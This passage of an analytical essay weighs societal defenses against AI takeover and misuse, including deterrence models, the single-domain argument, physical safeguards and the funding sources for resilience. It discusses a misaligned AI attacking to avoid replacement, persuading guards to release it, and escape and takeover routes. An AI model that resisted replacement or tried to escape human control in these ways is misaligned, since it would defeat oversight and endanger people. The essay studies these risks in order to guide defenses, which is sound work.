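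His first point is hard to answer by adding more defenses, because the attack that matters may be one that none of them covers. General protections such as air filters and manual valves help somewhat, but not against an attack that needs neither air nor software. The point about variety is easier to investigate, since researchers can measure how often models from different companies fail in the same way.

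Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, had not yet read Buterin's essay when he commented on the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He noted that some people had developed psychosis after long conversations with chatbots, and that nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of it. Even COVID-19 did not lead to massive investment in defenses or end experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

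This objection is about people more than technology, and the slow growth of the American respirator stockpile supports it. Buterin agrees that some of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he replies that in *AI 2027*, AI transforms the economy within a few years. Defenders would still have to choose to use the added productive capacity for filters and sensors, and Yudkowsky's examples give little reason to assume they would.

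### When a likely failure would deter an attack

If Buterin is right that the risk of even partial failure would deter a powerful AI from attacking, defenses can help even if they would probably lose. A simple model, which Buterin doesn't use himself, illustrates when this works.

Let the value of getting everything the AI wants be 1. By waiting, it keeps a share *s*. By attacking, it wins everything with chance *p* and otherwise ends up with nothing, so the attack is worth *p* on average. The AI attacks when

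*p* > *s*

Defenses lower *p*. The table assumes that they lower it from 90% to 50%.

| The AI's position | Share kept by waiting (*s*) | Without defenses (*p* = 0.9) | With defenses (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs most of the economy | 0.80 | Attacks | Waits |
| Has a modest but secure role | 0.30 | Attacks | Attacks |
| Expects replacement soon | 0.01 | Attacks | Attacks |

Consensus-1 already controls the world, so its *s* might be 0.95. Lowering its chance of success from 99% to 90% would then be enough to deter it, which is why Buterin can settle for defenses that usually fail. But the defenses deter it only while they keep up, and an AI with that much power can weaken them while it waits. If it expects its chance of success to return to 99% within two years, it will attack later.

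Defenses would hardly deter an AI that expects to be replaced, because they would have to push its chance of success below 1%. This case may be common. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) argues that a system that wants to survive and expects deletion has good reason to act even if it will probably fail. The paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. An AI might also attack too early because it overestimates itself, in which case its real chance of success would not affect its decision.

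Plans for an emergency shutdown make deterrence harder, since a system that expects people to switch it off has less to lose by attacking. Off switches are still worth having because they make an attack less likely to succeed, even though they do less to discourage one.

People could also raise *s* by offering the AI a share of resources. Davidson points out that a small share may satisfy an AI that gains less from each additional unit. If the value of resources rises with their square root, for example, 1% of all resources provides 10% of the total value. The AI will then attack only if its chance of success exceeds 10%, instead of 1%.

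The 2026 scenario also depends on offering its two misaligned systems 75% of space. They expect almost nothing from waiting, so under the model even a 10% chance of success would justify an attack. They accept the deal because it is worth more to them than attacking. They can demand so much partly because even a failed attack would kill many people. Masks, backup power and other measures that limit the damage would weaken that threat, and people might then keep more than a quarter of space.

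### One open route is enough

Many safety plans use the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect layers protect the same target and an attack has to get through a hole in each one. Barten and Martin point out that this fails if an attacker can win in one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover, however good the defenses are in other domains. They call this the single domain theorem.

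They state it without numbers, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose an AI could take over by any of five independent routes, and defenders have a 90% chance of blocking each one. The chance that defenders block all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which leaves the AI a 41% chance of finding at least one open.

| Chance of blocking each route | All 2 routes hold | All 5 routes hold | All 10 routes hold |
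|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Defenders would have to block each of the five routes with about 98% probability to keep all of them closed 90% of the time. If they instead placed five independent layers on a single route, and each stopped 90% of attacks, one attack in 100,000 would get through. Five equally good measures can therefore be nearly perfect or quite weak, depending on whether the attacker has to defeat all of them or only one.

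Both calculations assume that the defenses fail independently. If one hack can disable all five layers, their combined protection falls back toward 90%. But if all five routes are blocked by the same security system, and that system is sound, all five may stay blocked more than 59% of the time.

The 41% figure also assumes that the AI can try every route or tell in advance which is open. If people would notice the first failed attempt and stop the AI, its chance of success is only 10%. Judging each route separately therefore understates the value of detection.

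Barten and Martin also describe a legal disadvantage for defenders. A misaligned AI can break into computers, steal money and blackmail people, while an AI that protects the public has to obey the law. Defenders have legitimate funding, public credibility and help from the authorities, but these may not outweigh the disadvantage.

Defenders are at a larger disadvantage when the developer is reckless. Anyone may stop a dangerous AI with its owner's permission. If the owner doesn't see a threat, perhaps only the police may act, and only once the AI has broken a law in their territory. An AI that gained power legally, through persuasion and trade, might give them no grounds to intervene until it was too late.

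### Limits that more intelligence cannot remove

Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who studied electromagnetic pulses and internet shutdowns, also wrote the more hopeful *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* with Heitzenrater. They propose building defenses on limits of computation, information and physics that would bind even a superintelligence. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't claim that a perfect defense is possible.

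Their example is a secret message from Alice to Bob that an AI is trying to read. As the assumed AI grows more capable, Alice and Bob keep their encryption key offline, shield their equipment so that no signals escape, and use codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they turn to a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. A six-letter coded text could then mean ATTACK, RETURN or any other six letters, depending on the key, so even an AI with unlimited intelligence couldn't work out the message without the key.

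The AI could instead persuade someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider persuasion uncertain and likely to expose the AI, and recommend requiring several people to approve an important action. If an AI had an independent 50% chance of persuading each of three guards, it would persuade all three 12.5% of the time, and any guard who refused could raise the alarm. But the guards are not independent if the AI can impersonate their shared boss. In an informal experiment more than a decade ago, Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and often talked a human guard into releasing it, though some guards held out.

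Critics object that human attackers have already defeated some of these safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. A shielded room also fails if someone carries the data out.

The number of things that need protection is an even larger problem. A one-time pad can guarantee that a message stays secret, but no comparable guarantee exists for a country's food, water, vehicles and weapons. The AI might not have to defeat most of these defenses if killing 1% of the population would frighten the rest into obedience. It might also invent a weapon that nobody planned for.

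The critics still support trying, because a defense that stopped a superintelligence would work whether the AI came from a careless company, a hostile state, or a criminal with a modified open-weight model. Such a defense would mean giving fewer people access to dangerous weapons and the controls of vital infrastructure, and ensuring that an AI would have to persuade more people before it could misuse either. Governments can begin both without knowing how capable AI will become.

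### Three different opponents

Some of the disagreement arises because people have different AI systems in mind. The defenses have their best chance against early systems near human level. Barten and Martin think such a system might attack soon after escaping, through mass hacking of power and finance, attempts to get someone to make a known pathogen, or blackmail. DNA screening, software patches and offline backups are meant to counter these methods. Ordinary monitoring also caught OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, though those agents were attempting much less.

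Even human-level AIs could be hard to beat if there were enough of them. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. His estimate assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036 and that running it takes far less computing power than training it. If copies in different companies cooperated, he argues, a balance of power among their owners wouldn't protect people.

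In a comment on Barten and Martin's post, Seth Herd says defenses like theirs would help against AI of roughly human ability but not against a system that can innovate and plan at a truly superhuman level. He calls them a stopgap that would provide months to years of improved safety. That could still be crucial if people used the time to agree on controls or learned to make stronger systems trustworthy.

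Buterin is mainly concerned with a superintelligence that has rivals. How to defend against it depends largely on whether only another superintelligent agent can stop it. *Option control*, an essay on AI alignment, examines this hypothesis, but nobody has good evidence for or against it. If it is true, defenders need at least one trustworthy system close behind the leader, and filters and secure software can only give that system time to act. If it is false, enough physical and legal barriers might work without such a system.

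Buterin is almost as pessimistic as his critics about defending against a superintelligence without rivals. He writes that defense is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up even somewhat. A reckless developer that keeps its lead could produce this situation.

Outsiders can make a single dominant AI less likely by helping other developers keep up, but wider access to powerful models shortens the adaptation buffer and gives human attackers more capable tools. Buterin accepts some of that risk to avoid a single dominant AI, though he doesn't think making a model open source is enough to justify speeding up the frontier. He would rather slow the leaders down through a treaty on the most advanced computing hardware. He says governments must not exempt their militaries, which he expects to push hard for an exemption.

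## Who pays for the defenses and what to build first

Money spent on a stockpile of masks can't also fund a campaign for a treaty. One of the richest funders of defenses against AI is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Almost all its wealth is a stake in the company, so it is a good case for asking what would happen to such funding if a leading developer became reckless.

### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience program

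Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI, now leads the program. His June 2026 essay, *Resilience in the age of AI*, lists four areas for the first grants: engineered pandemics, cyber defense, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The biological grants will favor defenses that aren't specific to one pathogen, and much of the cyber money will go to organisations that can't afford strong defenses of their own.

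Both would still be useful if the leading developer were reckless. Grants for model safety would be less useful, because an outside institute can examine a closed model only if the company or a law gives it access. The grants for young people mostly address other harms.

The foundation has announced several sums that are easy to confuse. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience together, over an unspecified number of years. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion that year across its programs, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In June it was still finalizing more than $130 million in grants for the resilience program.

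Even the smallest of these sums is far more than the roughly $7.6 million the foundation gave away in 2024. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grants for all purposes over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. At that rate, it would need almost 17 years to commit $25 billion. The $130 million for resilience would fund the pathogen-sequencing network proposed in *The four pillars* for a little over a year, or buy about 3 million respirators at $40 each.

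It is hard to judge how well the OpenAI Foundation is choosing its resilience grants. Zaremba promised to announce them soon, but on October 1 the foundation's website still listed his June essay as the latest news on the program. By contrast, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes individual projects among more than $125 million in grants for health data.

### If the developer behind the money turns reckless

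Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the OpenAI foundation's tax filing. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $27 billion of shares. It started the year with about $14 million.

OpenAI's valuation has risen from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. But CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. A disaster caused by its models could wipe out much of the value of OpenAI's shares just when society most needed the money.

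A falling share price may still be the smaller problem. Even if the foundation's stake lost 80% of its 2025 value, it would be worth $33 billion, about 250 times the resilience grants announced in June, though the foundation might struggle to sell shares quickly, especially before the stock market listing expected in 2027.

The larger problem is who decides how to spend the foundation's money. The foundation controls OpenAI, as CNA's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption* notes, and the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, became OpenAI's chair in 2023. If OpenAI turned reckless, the foundation's board would have either agreed to the change or failed to prevent it. That board might keep buying masks, but it would be much less likely to fund an investigation of OpenAI's agents or a campaign to restrain the company, since either could reduce the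 value of the foundation's assets.

But this control is also a safeguard that grants can't provide, because the foundation could replace the company's directors if the company were becoming dangerous. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September. He can't make that decision alone, but persuading the board to use its power could protect people more than another round of grants.

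A grant is safest from a change in the funder's policy once it has been paid. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 local nonprofits, which may use any company's AI tools or none. If the foundation made resilience grants on the same terms and paid them in full upfront, the work could continue whatever happened at OpenAI.

Help in the form of OpenAI's products would be much less dependable, because a reckless developer could cancel it at any time. In OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the company, not the foundation, committed $1 billion in September to help water systems, power grids, local governments and similar organisations find and fix software flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that this commitment is credit for OpenAI's products, which the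 company wants defenders to use within six months.

### Funders that don't depend on OpenAI

Britain's AISI also funds research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. The British government announced up to £8.5 million for these grants in May 2024. This is small next to the OpenAI Foundation's budget. No AI company can cut off the funding, though a future British government could.

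AISI's testing is more vulnerable than its grants because a reckless developer could refuse to take part. Founders Pledge (2026), a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, points out that AISI and its American counterpart can test models before release only if developers agree. Founders Pledge has many donors, so no single AI company could stop its grants, but its donors' interests can change too.

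Grants from the AI industry as a whole are also small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants totaling a little over $5 million, including one to the California Institute of Technology for detecting proteins that mimic known biological threats. The forum represents AI developers, so its funding is less independent of them than AISI's.

Governments can also buy the equipment themselves. Two American federal departments bought 2.7 million reusable respirators in 2023 and 2024. At the usual retail price of $20 to $80 each, these would have cost between $54 million and $216 million.

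| Funding | Amount | Date | If OpenAI turned reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants | Over $130 million | Being finalized in June 2026 | New grants would be in doubt |
| OpenAI's Daybreak credit | $1 billion | Six months from September 2026 | The company could withdraw it |
| AISI's resilience research grants | Up to £8.5 million | Announced in May 2024 | No direct effect |
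| Federal respirator purchases | $54–216 million (estimate) | 2023–2024 | No effect |

The two sums that depend on OpenAI total over $1.1 billion, several times the other two combined. Independent funders can't match that, so they would do more good by paying for work the foundation has reason to avoid, such as outside investigations of AI companies.

### Five criteria and three projects

A funder that wants to prepare for a reckless developer can ask five things about a project:

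1. Can it work without the developer's cooperation or its best model?
2. Can people put it in place before the danger arrives?
3. Does it protect against attackers whom nobody has identified, including an AI system?
4. Is it hard for an attacker to corrupt or switch off?
5. Is it still worth having if the developer turns out to be careful?

The fifth matters because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is reckless today, and a project that helps only in a disaster is harder to justify and keep funding.

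The table applies these criteria to three projects. The first is the proposed stockpile of 30 million reusable respirators. The second would give water utilities offline backups and train their staff to run pumps and valves by hand. The third gives the same utilities credit for Daybreak.

| Criterion | Respirators | Backups and manual operation | Daybreak credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the developer | Yes | Yes | No |
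| Ready in time | Only if buying speeds up | Yes, at many sites | Yes |
| Works against unknown attackers | Yes, if the germ is airborne | Yes, if they attack through software | Partly, by removing flaws anyone could use |
| Hard to corrupt | Yes | Yes, if the backups stay offline | No, if the model can't be trusted |
| Useful with a careful developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Respirators do well on every criterion except speed. Federal purchases have been far too slow to fill the stockpile in time, so a funder should first find out whether manufacturers can deliver faster. A firm multi-year order might persuade them to expand their factories.

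Backups and manual operation are the best choice of the three for a small funder, since each utility that prepares is safer whether or not the others do. The main cost is staff time, and utilities would have to keep up the training after the first grant ran out.

Daybreak is a good project today, but it is poorly suited to a reckless developer. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credit and technical help. Help Net Security reports that their teams found flaws, wrote patches and confirmed that the patches worked while the water systems kept running. But a utility that relied on the service would be showing its code and weaknesses to a company that might later turn reckless.

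Utilities should probably still accept the offer. A patch they have installed and tested keeps working if the credit disappears, so they can use the six months to fix old flaws and find out which equipment depends on an outside connection. They should avoid relying on Daybreak alone to detect attacks.

How a utility should divide scarce staff time between the two water projects depends on how likely the developer is to turn reckless. Suppose, for illustration, that Daybreak is worth 10 units to a utility if OpenAI stays careful and nothing if it turns reckless, while manual operation is worth 6 units in either case. Daybreak is then the better use of time only if the chance of recklessness is below 40%. The true threshold is probably lower, because attacks are more likely when the developer is reckless, so protection that still works is worth more in that case.

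A project can also become dependent on a developer gradually. Exame's *OpenAI anuncia programa de biodefesa para organizações que utilizem sua IA* (2026) reports that SecureBio's detection team, which looks for new outbreaks in wastewater and nasal swabs, uses OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind model. Early detection doesn't require that model, but a team that built all its analysis around it might be unable to work without it. Funders could ask such teams to show once a year that their systems still run without the developer's model.

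### What the money could do elsewhere

Even a good defense may be a poor use of money if something else would reduce the risk more. Suppose that misuse of AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and takeover by a misaligned system carries a 30% risk. A funder can spend the same money either on defenses that cut the first risk by 80% or on political and technical work that cuts the second by 5%. All these figures are illustrative.

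defenses against misuse: 2% × 80% = 1.6 percentage points

work against takeover: 30% × 5% = 1.5 percentage points

The two are almost equal, although one sounds far more successful than the other. The next table shows how large a cut in takeover risk would match the 1.6 points from the defenses.

| Assumed risk of takeover | Cut needed to match the defenses |
|---|---|
| 2% | 80% |
| 10% | 16% |
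| 30% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 3.2% |

Someone who thinks takeover is about as likely as catastrophic misuse should therefore fund the defenses, unless work to reduce takeover risk is extremely effective. But if the risk of takeover is 50%, even work that removes 4% of that risk is a better choice than the defenses.

The comparison also depends on how the two risks combine. Simple subtraction works if at most one of the two disasters can happen, so that the 2% and the 30% describe separate futures. If the risks are independent, both could happen, and preventing a misuse disaster averts catastrophe only if there is also no takeover. The chance of avoiding both starts at 0.98 × 0.70, or 68.6%. The defenses raise it by 1.1 points and the work against takeover raises it by 1.5, so the ranking reverses even though the original estimates stay the same.

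Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The nearest figure for misuse is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, which covered one kind of biological disaster in a single year. There are no past cases of takeover to count. The 5% estimate is the most speculative, because it requires guessing whether a campaign will lead to a law, whether the government will enforce it and how much safer the law would make people.

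The example leaves out some benefits of both options. Offline backups might make a takeover slightly harder, and if the defenses cut takeover risk by 1%, they would save another 0.3 points. A law that slowed the leading developer would also reduce misuse by giving defenders more time. The example also treats the two disasters as equally bad, but people might recover from an engineered epidemic and not from a takeover.

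Finally, funders rarely have to put all their money into one option. The first $100 million for a neglected defense will usually achieve more than the tenth $100 million, because it pays for the easiest work. So even a funder who believed every number in the example might split the money, giving more to whichever side others were neglecting.

### Resilience, time or restraint

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a strong case for putting resilience first in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. Since nobody knows which risks will prove serious, they prefer measures that help in many possible futures. They oppose keeping AI in a few hands because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

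Jackson also argues that a country benefits economically from AI only to the extent that the gains exceed the damage from accidents and attacks. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 30 to incidents, while a second starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 10. The second country's total net gains overtake the first's nine years after the first country started. So even a government that cares mainly about competition has a reason to pay for defenses.

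This case is strongest if AI causes many disasters that societies can survive. Jackson focuses on these futures, which fall between abundance and extinction. The case is weaker if a single failure could be permanent, because a country that doesn't survive an accident can't learn from it.

Others value defenses mainly because they give society more time. In August 2026 more than 100 technology and security companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter about a "narrowing window" before AI-enabled attacks put critical public services at severe risk. The signatories urged AI companies to give defenders access to their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026). Many signatories sell security products and stand to gain from the warning, but the slow pace of patching supports it.

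Defenses that last only a few years can be very valuable if people use those years to gain control of AI development. Otherwise, they only postpone the danger. A funder who supports defenses because they provide time should also support efforts to gain that control.

The most detailed proposal for what should happen next is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan but speaks only for himself, describes how it would restrain AI development:

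1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and the heavy power use of large data centers. The project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing.
4. They set a limit on how capable AI may become and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and spend roughly ten years using those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

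By the project's estimate, a country that hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to build a decisively powerful AI with them. The agreement would not depend on trust between the two governments or any company's goodwill. A reckless developer would get chips only under license and would have to run them under inspection.

The main argument for putting political pressure first is that an enforced limit on AI would reduce the danger from every route to disaster, including ones nobody has thought of, while respirators and backups each block only some. Supporters of a limit also don't need to win the argument today. Astral Codex Ten cites Milton Friedman's view that major political change happens in a crisis and favors whoever has a plausible plan ready.

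But Plan A assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, and the deal would have to last for many years. Astral Codex Ten itself notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The technology for monitoring the data centers would also take one or two years to build. Defenses could protect people during that time, so even someone who puts restraint first has a reason to fund some.

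Much of the disagreement between these views is about the risk of takeover (the first column of the table above), so better evidence about respirators or software patches would do little to settle it. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations would probably put that risk near the top row, where only an extraordinarily successful campaign could be worth as much as the defenses. The AI Futures Project's scenarios suggest a much higher risk, at which even a campaign with a small chance of success is worth a lot.

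Since it may stay unsettled for years, funders can divide the work by how independent they are of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation can pay for masks, air filters and help for water utilities without threatening its own assets. Funders with no stake in an AI company are better placed to support monitoring technology, legal work and political pressure, and should give those a larger share of their money than they would if the foundation didn't exist.

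### Whether defenses give developers an excuse

If society pays for protection, AI companies may feel free to take more risks. When legislators propose a limit on its models, a company could point to its grants for defenses, and legislators might agree that the problem was being handled. A company could also use Zaremba's essay this way. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which he now calls "only one part of the puzzle". He also calls alignment critical and funds work on it, but a less careful company could leave that out when quoting him.

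How much this matters depends on the risk. In the earlier example, the defenses cut misuse risk from 2% to 0.4%, so developers' extra risk-taking would cancel the gain only if it raised misuse risk fivefold, which seems unlikely. But suppose the defenses do nothing about the 30% risk of takeover, and developers' extra risk-taking raises both risks by the same proportion. An increase of just over 5% in each would then cancel the whole benefit.

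Societal defenses are unlikely to change a reckless developer's behavior much, because by definition it was not going to slow down anyway. They do more harm when a careful company uses them as an excuse to relax or a government uses them as an excuse to drop a law. Funders can make that excuse harder to use by saying plainly what each defense doesn't cover and by refusing to let a company present its grants as a substitute for safeguards.

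Refusing to build the defenses would be a poor way to pressure developers. The people left unprotected would mostly be hospital patients and water customers, who have little influence over an AI company. They would need protection even if the pressure worked, because one company's restraint doesn't stop criminals from using another company's model or an open-weight model that is already public.
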